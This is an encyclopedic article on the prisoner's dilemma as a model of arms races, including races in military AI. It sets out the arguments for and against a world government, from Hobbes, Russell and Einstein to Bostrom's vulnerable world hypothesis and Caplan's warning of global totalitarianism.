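# The prisoner's dilemma and the case for and against a world government to prevent arms races in dangerous technologies

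## The prisoner's dilemma and its use as a model of arms races

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in the mathematical sense, meaning a simplified model of a choice whose result depends on what someone else chooses. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected. Since the Cold War, strategists and political scientists have used the game as a model of arms races, in which the players are rival states, cooperating means not building a weapon, and defecting means building it.

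If arms races fit the prisoner's dilemma, good sense on both sides will not stop them, and some people conclude that only a world government could. Others answer that rivals can restrain each other without one, or that a world government would be more dangerous than the arms races it ended. Most of the historical examples in this debate involve nuclear and biological weapons, and the main current example is military AI.

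### Origin

After the Second World War the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, recruited mathematicians to study military strategy. It took up game theory because it might apply to global nuclear strategy, according to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. The current text of *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to two of these recruits, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher. Early in 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times, to see whether real people would settle on the outcome that theory predicted. The colleagues did not always defect. John Nash, whose idea of equilibrium was being tested, replied that this did not make defection irrational in a game played only once.

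The mathematician Albert Tucker invented the story of the prisoners to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. Rasmusen (2005) dates Tucker's handout, "A Two-Person Dilemma", to May 1950; the name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in 1957. The police hold two suspects in separate cells and can prove only a minor offence. A prosecutor makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both serve a token sentence. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

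### The payoffs

Four letters stand for the four results a player can get. T, the temptation, is the payoff for defecting while the other cooperates. R, the reward, goes to each when both cooperate, and P, the punishment, to each when both defect. S, the sucker's payoff, is for cooperating while the other defects. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. With T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0, and with two states A and B as the players, the table looks like this (A's payoff comes first in each cell):

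| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 for restraint and 5 for building, so A should build. If B builds, A gets 0 for restraint and 1 for building, so A should still build. Game theorists call building a dominant strategy because it is the best choice whatever the other player does. B faces the same payoffs, so both build and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had restrained.

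That result is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. If both states show restraint, either can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by building. If only one has built, the other can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by building too. But if both have built, a state that stops on its own falls from 1 to 0. The equilibrium is therefore stable, even though each state would get 3 instead of 1 under joint restraint.

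The argument assumes little about the players. A needs to know only its own payoffs and does not have to guess what B will do. A state would build even if it knew for certain that its rival would hold back.

All this depends only on how the four payoffs rank. Some definitions also require R to be at least the average of T and S, which is true of the payoffs used here (3 against 2.5). Two players therefore cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by both showing restraint every time.

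Building can also be the dominant choice in a game that is not a prisoner's dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game with T=2.4, P=2, R=1 and S=0.6. Unsafe development is the better choice in every round, and two unsafe players do better in that round than two careful ones. This order, T > P > R > S, is called Deadlock, and it gives the players no reason to want an agreement. The experiment became a dilemma only because unsafe play also built up a risk of disaster. Once the maximum risk passed about 13 percent, two careful players did better over the whole race than two unsafe ones. To call an arms race a prisoner's dilemma, one therefore has to show that R exceeds P, meaning that both sides would prefer neither having the weapon to both having it.

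### Two powers and autonomous weapons

Take two powers that must each decide whether to field weapons that select and attack targets without human approval. Restraint means that a person still approves each strike. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, a set of test scenarios for AI models, include a version of this choice in which a defence minister is negotiating with the country's main rival. With that scenario as a guide, the four payoffs stand for the following:

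- T: one power automates while the other keeps its limits. It gains a decisive edge in the air, strong deterrence and prestige.
- R: both keep their limits. They stay at rough military parity, with less chance of accidental escalation and lower moral and diplomatic costs.
- P: both automate. Neither gains on the other, both have spent heavily, and each lives with the risk of misfires and miscalculation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds the danger that such weapons, facing each other, could escalate before humans can intervene.
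- S: one power keeps its limits while the other quietly automates. The rival's drone swarms outmatch its piloted aircraft and manned air defences.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the scenario to fit the game, so it illustrates the mapping but isn't evidence of how a real ministry ranks these outcomes. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) has such evidence from an older contest, a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built a line, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage (T). If Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off (S). If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be neither better nor worse off (P). The memorandum therefore favoured building. Jervis points out that it left out what would happen if neither built. Without a value for R, readers can't tell from it whether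 Britain and Russia were in a prisoner's dilemma, in Deadlock, or in a game where both would have been content not to build.

### What the model leaves out

The basic game has two players. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) defends this simplification for superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans) because few states have the computing power and talent to build it. That defence is weaker for cheap drones, which more states can build. Adding players can also make restraint more fragile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Philip Pettit's case of a "foul-dealer", a lone holdout who stays armed when everyone else disarms and can leave the others worse off than if nobody had disarmed. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries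 for AI that could replace human thought in most or all economic and military work, but acknowledges that there are overlapping races among states, firms and researchers.

In the model, each state is a single actor with fixed preferences, whereas real states have elections, budgets and arms industries. Jervis notes that leaders who favour restraint cannot bind their successors, and that cooperation is especially hard where a military-industrial complex makes arms valuable in themselves. In the table, such pressure raises the payoff for building, whether the rival holds back (T) or also builds (P).

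The prisoner's dilemma also leaves out error. Its players know their payoffs and act as they intend. In Jervis's account, however, decision makers act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. A government can mistake a rival's test for a deployment, and a weapon can fire by accident.

The prisoner's dilemma can describe an arms race between a strong state and a weak one, because it doesn't compare one player's payoffs with the other's. Each state only has to rank its own outcomes in the order T > R > P > S. The model fails when the states' rankings differ. In Roussel and colleagues' model, for example, a frontrunner that fears catastrophe may pause from a position of strength, while the laggard races on because it sees a small chance to overtake.

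The game also has only one round, but real rivals interact repeatedly and can respond to each other's moves. This gives them a reason to cooperate that the payoff table omits.

### The trust dilemma and chicken

Small changes in the order of the payoffs produce different games, and the same facts often fit more than one. Cobben and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to sort 1,612 entries from a repository of AI risks into six standard two-player games. The model classified 604 of them as involving real strategic interaction and matched each of those to three games on average. Two alternatives to the prisoner's dilemma matter most for arms races.

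In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, joint restraint is each side's first choice. The older name comes from Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag together but go hungry if a companion runs off after a hare. The order is now R > T > P > S (some versions let T and P tie, or put P above T). Exchanging the values of T and R in the running example gives:

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
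| **A restrains** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A now does best to restrain too (5 against 3). If B builds, A does best to build (1 against 0). The game has two equilibria, joint restraint and a race, and both sides prefer the first. According to Jervis, a state in a prisoner's dilemma has offensive as well as defensive reasons to defect, while a state in a stag hunt defects mainly out of fear.

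Whether restraint is the better choice depends on p, the probability that the rival also restrains. Restraint is worth 5p on average and building is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), so restraint is better whenever p is above one third. This threshold varies widely with the payoffs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, two hunters get 4 each for the stag and a sure 3 for a hare, so each needs to be more than 75 percent confident that the other will hunt the stag. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the game to model a race to superintelligence, with payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone (taking the column player's payoff first in the paper's table, as its definition requires). With those payoffs, restraint is better whenever p is above one ninth.

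Chicken takes its name from two drivers heading straight at each other. Here the worst outcome is that neither gives way, so P drops below S and the order is T > R > S > P:

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each state now does best by doing the opposite of its rival, building if the rival restrains itself and giving way if the rival builds. In both stable outcomes in the table, one state builds and the other gives way. Since each would rather be the builder, each has a reason to be the first to commit visibly to building, and if both commit, they get the collision. An arms race fits this game when a mutual build-up would be so likely to end in ruin that being outmatched is the lesser evil. Cobben and colleagues pair the game with brinkmanship, the practice of pushing a crisis towards disaster so that the other side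 backs down.

### Anarchy and the security dilemma

Unlike the suspects in Tucker's story, states can talk to each other and sign promises, but no authority above them can enforce their agreements. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, a term that does not imply disorder. Under anarchy, states face what Jervis calls the security dilemma: many of the ways a state can make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain before the First World War, for example, needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do that could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies, whatever the British intended. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that the term "security dilemma" goes back to John Herz in 1950. Jervis thinks that the fear of being exploited, and so receiving the payoff S, drives the dilemma more than anything else. A state that could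 survive being cheated can wait to see what others do. Opponents of a crash programme to build the American hydrogen bomb thought the margin of safety was wide enough even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters expected catastrophe in that case.

### The range of remedies

According to Jervis, cooperation becomes more likely when R or S rises, when T or P falls, or when each side more strongly expects the other to cooperate. That expectation alone can be enough to produce cooperation in a trust dilemma. It doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because each side does best by building even if it expects the other to hold back. The proposed remedies differ mainly in how much power states give up and in who punishes a state that defects.

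Informal restraint is the least demanding arrangement. Each side holds back for as long as the other appears to, without a written agreement or inspectors, and the only penalty for building is that the rival builds too. A treaty with inspections adds written limits and verification, meaning agreed ways of checking that the parties keep to those limits. Katzke and Futerman propose such a treaty for superintelligence. They point out that verification does not change the payoffs but makes defection visible, so a state that defects can expect its rival to follow. The parties remain sovereign. Hobbes described such arrangements in 1651 as leagues between states with no power above them, and thought them "profitable for the time they last" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, 2006). Kant's federation of peoples is a similar arrangement, since it would secure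 its members' freedom without acquiring the powers of a state.

The other remedies add an enforcer, a third party that can punish a state for defecting without that state's consent. A limited supranational authority would have binding powers over only one technology. It might license laboratories, inspect them on its own initiative, or run the only permitted project itself. A federal world government would unite all states under one political authority that makes and enforces law but leaves them to run many of their own affairs. The Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a European version in 1713, in which a permanent congress of princes would settle every dispute and all members would take up arms together against any prince who defied it.

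If one state dominated the rest, it would end the anarchy among them without needing their consent. Dante wanted a universal monarch because two equal rulers in conflict need a third with jurisdiction over both. In the modern version, a state would dominate by gaining a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. Katzke and Futerman describe a current of American opinion that expects superintelligence to confer such a lead. People who hold this view want a coalition of democracies to develop superintelligence first and use it to protect liberal democracy against authoritarian rivals.

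## The case for a world government

Supporters of a world government believe that lesser remedies fail because they leave the great powers stronger than anything that could restrain them. Their argument has four premises:

1. In some technologies, the race between rival states is a prisoner's dilemma, and the cost of a mutual race could be catastrophic.
2. Promises between rivals do not bind them.
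3. Only an enforcer can change the payoffs enough to make restraint the better choice.
4. An enforcer over great powers must be stronger than any of them.

If all four hold, only an authority above every state can stop such races.

The argument requires a true prisoner's dilemma, in which both states gain if an enforcer stops them from racing. In Deadlock, where each state prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint, an enforcer could still make both hold back, but both would be worse off by their own preferences. Promises do not bind states because they do not change the payoffs. If the other state holds back, a state that has promised restraint still gets 5 for building and 3 for keeping its word.

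The most contested claim is that only an enforcer can change the payoffs. Critics of world government think a rival's retaliation can be a sufficient penalty. The enforcer would also need to be strong, because a state with nuclear weapons can refuse to pay a fine or admit an inspector. The political scientist Alexander Wendt calls this the problem of "unauthorized violence by rogue Great Powers" (quoted by Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*).

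### How a penalty changes the game

Suppose an enforcer has probability q of catching a state that builds, and then imposes a penalty F, measured in the same units as the payoffs. The expected penalty for building is qF. If its rival refrains, a state gets T − qF by building and R by refraining. If its rival builds, it gets P − qF by building and S by refraining. Restraint is therefore the better reply to a rival that refrains when qF is greater than T − R, and to a rival that builds when qF is greater than P − S. When qF exceeds both, restraint is dominant.

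In the running example T − R is 2 and P − S is 1, so the expected penalty must exceed 2. If the enforcer catches half of all violations, the penalty itself must exceed 4. If it catches one in ten, the penalty must exceed 20. With a 50 percent chance of detection and a penalty of 5, the table becomes:

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| **A builds** | 2.5, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |

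A now does better by showing restraint whether B does (3 rather than 2.5) or doesn't (0 rather than −1.5), and the same is true for B. Both therefore show restraint and get 3, and neither incurs the penalty as long as both believe it would be enforced.

A penalty that is too small can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken. This happens with an expected penalty of 1.5, which makes building alone worth 3.5 and a mutual race worth −0.5. The condition qF > 2 also assumes that the enforcer never punishes an innocent state. If the enforcer wrongly punishes a restrained state with probability w, the condition becomes (q − w)F > 2. With a 50 percent chance of detection and a 10 percent chance of wrongful punishment, the penalty must exceed 5 instead of 4.

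An enforcer would also work in the other two games from the previous section. The chicken example needs the same expected penalty of 2, because T − R is the same. The trust dilemma needs an expected penalty of only 1, and reassurance might be enough there without any penalty.

A court with the power to impose heavy fines would be enough, without a world government, if states had to obey it and the stakes were modest. The case for something stronger rests on weapons that could destroy a state or give it a decisive advantage. If S, the payoff for showing restraint while the rival builds, is −1,000 instead of 0, a state that is 99 percent sure of its rival's restraint can still expect about −7 from restraint and about 5 from building. According to Craig, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff reasoned this way in 1946, when they held that even a "99% guarantee" against Soviet cheating would not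 be enough. He concludes that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would have disarmed permanently under anything weaker than an authoritative world government.

A fine large enough to outweigh such stakes is hard to imagine, and a state that had already won a decisive advantage could refuse to pay it. Supporters therefore want the enforcer to hold the weapons itself. In Craig's version, a world state would take every nuclear weapon from existing states and be able to stop any group from building more. He borrows from Wendt four features of such a state: a monopoly of force, its nations' acceptance of that force as legitimate, sovereignty, and the ability to act as a single agent. He considers the monopoly indispensable. Without it, he argues, the world government could not make nuclear powers obey its laws, and would eventually collapse or end up at war with one of them.

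### From Hobbes to the atomic bomb

The argument began as a defence of ordinary government. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes imagined a "state of nature" in which people live without a common power over them, and even those who want peace have reason to fear their neighbours. They can escape by giving up some of their liberty to a sovereign strong enough to protect them all. Each can then safely keep promises, because the sovereign will punish anyone who breaks them. Saint-Pierre applied the same reasoning to states in 1713, when he proposed a league of European princes.

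The atomic bomb made the case for world government urgent. In August 1945, *The Bomb and Civilization*, by the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, called Hiroshima a "combination of scientific triumph with political and moral failure" (Russell, 1945). Editors at McMaster University note that his policy for the next few years was already visible that month, including an argument for forcing world government on other states. In 1946 he made his case to scientists in "The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War", which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed in full after five American magazines had refused it, according to a catalogue of his letters (BRACERS, *Record Detail for 121383*).

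According to a report by The Spectator (1947), Russell thought resolutions to outlaw the bomb were futile. He thought a system of international control and inspection might prevent its manufacture in peacetime, but asked what would prevent it once a war had begun. His answer was a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons. This matters for the penalty formula because an inspector's report would no longer deter a state fighting for survival, which has little to fear from a penalty for breaking an arms agreement.

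Russell was also willing to threaten war to found the authority. For a few years only the United States had the bomb, and he wanted the West to use that advantage while it lasted. How far he went is disputed. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes calling for an attack on the Soviet Union from threatening one in the belief that the Soviets will give way, and finds only the threat in Russell's public statements from 1945 to 1947. In December 1947, Russell proposed an alliance so powerful that it could tell the Soviet Union to join or face war, and said he was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce". His confidence then faded. In March 1948, after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia, he still favoured the threat but offered no opinion on whether it would work. That May, he wrote in a private letter that he did not think the Russians would yield without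 war.

On Perkins's reading, the Soviet Union would have lost only its claimed right to arm itself and make war, and could have kept its socialist system. By contrast, Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, thinks that an ultimatum demanding the surrender of national sovereignty is hardly different from a call for war. In his view, the ultimatum rested on a utilitarian calculation that a nuclear war between two armed sides was likely if the Soviets got the bomb, and that an immediate, smaller war with only one nuclear power would be less terrible.

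The calculation relied on facts that Russell had wrong. Lackey gives the American stockpile as two bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and at most fifty in 1948. An American report of 1949 found that even a hundred accurately placed bombs could not stop the Red Army from moving west. In one exercise in 1948, a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, not a single bomber completed its mission as planned. Lackey suspects that the ultimatum alone might have led the Soviets to occupy Western Europe. The size of the stockpile was secret, so Russell could not have known these figures, but the penalty he wanted to threaten was much smaller than he believed. His plan illustrates why the enforcer's strength matters so much to the argument. An enforcer that only appears to be overwhelming may start the war it exists to prevent. (Whether anyone could found a world government peacefully is a question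 for its critics, taken up in the next section.)

The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, which ended the case for the threat, but Russell still supported the goal. The Swiss government banned the conference at which he was to give *Only world government can prevent the war nobody can win* (Russell, 1958). Scoop's *I Told You So. You Damned Fools* quotes the text, in which he still wanted "a single federal world government" with a monopoly of all the serious weapons. A year later he compared the nuclear standoff to the game of chicken, and Lackey found no earlier use of that comparison in the strategy works he searched.

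Albert Einstein had supported world government before nuclear weapons existed. In 1946, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed a government with a clear constitution, approved by the nations, that would settle conflicts between them by judicial decision and have sole control of offensive weapons. The next year he wrote about world government again in *The Atlantic*, in *Atomic War or Peace* (Einstein, 1947). In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), he proposed that no member be allowed to leave, and accepted that this created a risk of civil war. The ban follows from the argument for world government, because a state that was free to leave could do so to build weapons, and the other members would have to arm themselves against that possibility. Einstein thought world government was "certain to come in time", but that it was an open question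 what would have to be sacrificed for it.

Other prominent Americans joined the campaign, including Robert Hutchins, president of the University of Chicago, and the columnist Dorothy Thompson. They believed that only a world state could prevent a third world war fought with atomic weapons, and *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) emphasises that they were not acting mainly from idealism. The United World Federalists, founded in 1947, wanted to turn the United Nations into a federation with power over armaments. The Soviet Union opposed the Western proposals as attempts to impose American capitalism on the world, and the campaign faded in the early Cold War.

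### Later versions

Philosophers returned to the argument in the last decade of the Cold War. In *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987), Gregory Kavka named it the "Nuclear World Government Argument", meaning the claim by several writers of the time that nuclear weapons make Hobbes's reasoning apply to states. In the Hobbesian form of the argument, a sovereign protects people from each other's aggression and lets them prosper from cooperation that would otherwise be too risky. For states, the second benefit would include saving what they now spend on arming against each other.

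The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö broadened the case in *Global Democracy* (2008). He defended a world government answerable to an elected world parliament as a way to deal with war, global injustice and environmental damage. These wider aims give people more reasons to want a world government, but they also require much wider powers than preventing an arms race does. Someone could therefore accept the argument from the prisoner's dilemma and still reject Tännsjö's proposal.

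The political scientist Mathias Koenig-Archibugi argues that a world government may be more plausible and more desirable than people usually think, and that it need not lead to global tyranny. He concedes that few political philosophers agree. Even strong defenders of duties to people in other countries, such as Jürgen Habermas and Martha Nussbaum, stop short of endorsing a world state.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

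*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the most developed recent version of the argument and extends it from nuclear weapons to technologies that nobody has invented yet. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball so far to luck.

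He hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing serious crimes, and the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when their vital security is at stake. People and governments also have a wide range of motives, with many acting out of self-interest and a few willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so would greatly harm them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

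Bostrom describes four ways in which the world could be vulnerable, each with an imagined example:

- "Easy nukes" (Type 1): individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. If anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery, hundreds of people would probably each destroy at least one city.
- "Safe first strike" (Type 2a): powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do it.
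- "Worse global warming" (Type 2b): a great many people each have an incentive to do a little damage, and the total is devastating.
- "Surprising strangelets" (Type 0): a technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated people would go ahead with it because they misjudged the risk. The example is a physics experiment that turns the planet into strange matter.

Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario is the one closest to an arms race. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers could expect enough of their weapons to survive a surprise attack that they could retaliate, mainly because missile submarines were so hard to find. Bostrom imagines that submarines had instead been easy to track, that one nuclear explosion could have destroyed other weapons over a much wider area, and that nobody could have detected a missile launch in time. The side that struck first might then have escaped almost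 unharmed, or at least have believed that it would. Each side would have had reason to fear an attack, and would have known that its own fear made the other more afraid.

The first-strike scenario is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma, if each state would prefer peace to a successful first strike and would attack only for fear of being attacked. Bostrom acknowledges that the scenario would be much less alarming between countries that trust each other as Finland and Sweden do. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma if a successful attack brings gains that outweigh those of peace. Bostrom also gives an example of this, in which new technology makes land or physical resources valuable enough to be worth conquering. The argument for an enforcer is stronger in that case, because greater trust would not remove the incentive to attack.

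A Type 2a vulnerability can also arise without any plan to attack. Before the first nuclear test, Manhattan Project scientists calculated that an explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom imagines that they had instead found a 1 percent chance that it would, and needed ten more years of study to be sure. They might still have tested the bomb for fear that Hitler would get one first. He sees the same pattern in a possible race to superintelligence, where the leading developer may have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless. He also says biological weapons and vast swarms of killer drones could create a safe first strike.

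Bostrom considers other ways to protect a vulnerable world and finds them too limited. He thinks stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Changing people's motives might help where the outcome depends on only a few governments, but it would do little about easy nukes, because one remaining fanatic in each of several hundred cities could still devastate civilisation. That leaves "preventive policing" within states and "global governance" between them.

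Bostrom pairs preventive policing with global governance because neither can replace the other. A government with perfect control of its citizens could still launch a first strike itself. Better control might make war worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on efficient taxation, conscription and propaganda. Global governance can forbid governments to use a weapon, but cannot by itself stop a person from making one at home. Both would be needed if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions. Every country would have to watch its inhabitants closely enough to prevent it, and some authority would have to compel any country that refused. In Bostrom's extreme version of such policing, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software reports suspicious behaviour to human officers. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, monitoring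 the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

Bostrom writes that with effective global governance, the solution to the safe first strike "becomes trivial". The authority would ban the destructive use of the technology, order the weapons dismantled and inspect as intrusively as necessary. It might also keep its own arsenal in case a state broke the ban. The solution is trivial only because Bostrom defines this governance as the ability to secure cooperation even where states have very strong incentives to defect. He identifies the capacity the world would need but gives no reason to think that states can create it.

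He argues against waiting until a danger becomes obvious, because agreements can take decades to negotiate, while the time between recognising a vulnerability and having to act on it could be short. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real threat, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament.

Bostrom does not endorse a world government. He considers the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He sees the possibility that it is true as a reason to strengthen global governance and preventive policing, and thinks this reason grows with the probability. He expressly leaves open whether it outweighs dangers such as despotism, and suggests starting with narrower measures such as tighter oversight of biological laboratories.

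The capacity Bostrom has in mind is narrower than a world government, because it would have to deal only with the most dangerous problems and could leave states to run everything else. But it could also take forms that Russell and Einstein did not want, such as a single superpower able to impose its will in an emergency. Bostrom had earlier coined the term "singleton" for any world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which could be a democratic world republic or a global dictatorship. An argument that shows only the need for a singleton therefore gives no reason to expect a good one.

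### Are states like persons?

All these versions depend on treating states like the people in Hobbes's state of nature, but Hobbes wrote that anarchy among states does not cause the same misery, because states protect their subjects' work and trade. A farmer whose state has hostile neighbours can usually still plant and sell, while a farmer without a government may lose the harvest to any armed neighbour. People therefore have less reason to set up a sovereign over states than they had to set up the states.

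Rousseau was less comfortable with this arrangement, and suggested in 1756 that by forming states, people had prevented private wars "only to kindle national wars a thousand times more terrible". Modern supporters of world government add that weapons of mass destruction have removed the protection Hobbes relied on. The political theorist Daniel Deudney argued in the 1990s that advances in destructive technology had made states as vulnerable as individuals in the state of nature. Wendt used this point in 2003 as part of his case that a world state is inevitable, because states that are as easy to destroy as people have the same reason to submit to a common power. One can accept this comparison between states and individuals without supporting a world state. Deudney has since rejected a world state in favor of a system of mutual restraints, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

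Nuclear weapons weaken Hobbes's reason, but they do not make anarchy among states like his state of nature, where life is miserable every day. Under nuclear anarchy, most people have been able to work and trade as usual, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. People still face a risk of catastrophe, and the strength of the analogy depends on how large that risk is. A 1 percent annual chance of nuclear war would mean about a 63 percent chance of at least one in a century, while a 0.1 percent annual chance would mean about 10 percent. Experts disagree about the risk. Bostrom cites one estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war, but notes that Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, both prominent scholars of international security, think the risk was very low throughout.

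States that can retaliate after a surprise attack also differ from Hobbes's individuals, who can be killed in their sleep. Technology that let one state disarm another without warning, and so without fear of retaliation, would remove this difference and make the analogy between states and individuals closer.

Even then, military power would be far more concentrated among states than among the individuals Hobbes describes. In his account, others can kill even the strongest person, by stealth or by joining together, so a sovereign backed by the rest can overpower any individual who resists. The United States, Russia and China could each hold out against an authority formed by all other states, unless it had first handed over its weapons.

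## The case against a world government

If the United States, Russia and China handed their weapons to a common authority, nobody could force it to return them. Critics therefore ask what a world government would do with a monopoly of force, and how people could resist it or leave it. Many also think it will never exist, because rivals who distrust each other too much to disarm will also refuse to create an authority that disarms them.

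### Kant's soulless despotism

The classic warning comes from Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795), which imagines one power absorbing all the others and becoming a universal monarchy. Kant argued that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, and that "a soulless despotism, after crushing the germs of goodness, will finally lapse into anarchy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies two fears in this passage, that a world government might be strong enough to make humanity serve its interests, or that it might be so remote that its laws would mean little to anyone.

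Kant preferred a federation with no power to coerce its members. He relied on the character of the states, each of which would have a republican constitution, with the rule of law and representative government. He wrote that it is "the simplest thing in the world to go to war" where subjects are not citizens, and that a republic is less likely to fight without good reason. In terms of the payoff table, he hoped republics would gain less from arming alone, which would lower T.

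Kant objected to a world monarchy imposed by one power on the rest. He regarded a world republic of free and equal people as the ideal end of history, though he thought the states of his day could not achieve it. The American philosopher John Rawls drew on Kant's *Perpetual Peace* for a broader objection, as he expected any world government with the normal powers of a central government to become either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife.

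Part of Kant's reasoning is out of date. No government in 1795 could enforce its laws on the other side of the world, but *Why a World State is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003) points out that technology has since made it possible to project force across the whole planet. Size is therefore less likely to make a modern world government collapse, but a tyrannical one might last longer than Kant expected.

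### Totalitarianism without an outside world

The economist Bryan Caplan explains how a world tyranny might last in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). Totalitarian governments, such as those of Hitler, Stalin and Mao, try to control almost every part of their subjects' lives. Caplan observes that they were extremely stable while committed leaders held power, but vulnerable when a leader died or retired. Khrushchev turned away from Stalinism, Deng survived Mao and went on to reform China, and the Soviet Union collapsed largely because a reformer, Gorbachev, reached the top.

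In Caplan's account, totalitarian regimes produced reformers mainly because freer and richer countries existed alongside them. Senior officials were the most likely to see those countries, and many lost faith in their own system. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it could not borrow new ideas and fell behind. Eventually a rival might be able to remove it at little risk. The officials of a totalitarian world government would know of no better country, and the government could stagnate without falling behind a rival.

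New technology could help such a government choose loyal successors. Caplan suggests brain scans that expose doubters inside the ruling party, drugs or genetic selection that make people docile, and medicine that keeps a dictator alive indefinitely. He thinks better surveillance alone would add little, because regimes could already keep a nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. If he is right, the cameras in Bostrom's preventive policing scheme would be less dangerous than a reliable test of future leaders' beliefs.

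Caplan then estimates the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| No condition | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents remain free to decide | 3% |
| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
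| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan says these figures involve guesswork, and he did not derive them from data. He gives them because putting a number on a view makes it clear and forces its holder to revise it consistently. The figures show how much weight he puts on political unity, since 25 percent is 250 times 0.1 percent. If the last two rows covered every possible future, his overall figure of 5 percent would imply about a one in five chance that the world unites.

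The estimates rest on only a few totalitarian regimes, all of which had freer countries outside their borders, so nobody has seen how long one would last alone. Caplan's argument is also stronger on how a world tyranny could survive than on how a world government would become one. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect against totalitarianism better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, but that there was "at least a modest probability" of later decay, and by then no free country would remain outside it.

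He also thinks fear of catastrophe makes that decay more likely, because totalitarian movements have always claimed that a grave danger required great sacrifices. In a 2008 Econlib post, he warned that people who want a world government to deal with global catastrophes could be preparing the way for a worse catastrophe.

### Nowhere else to go

Ilya Somin, a legal scholar writing for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, objects even to a world government that stays democratic. People can now leave a country that oppresses or impoverishes them, which he calls voting with their feet, but under a world government they would have nowhere else to go.

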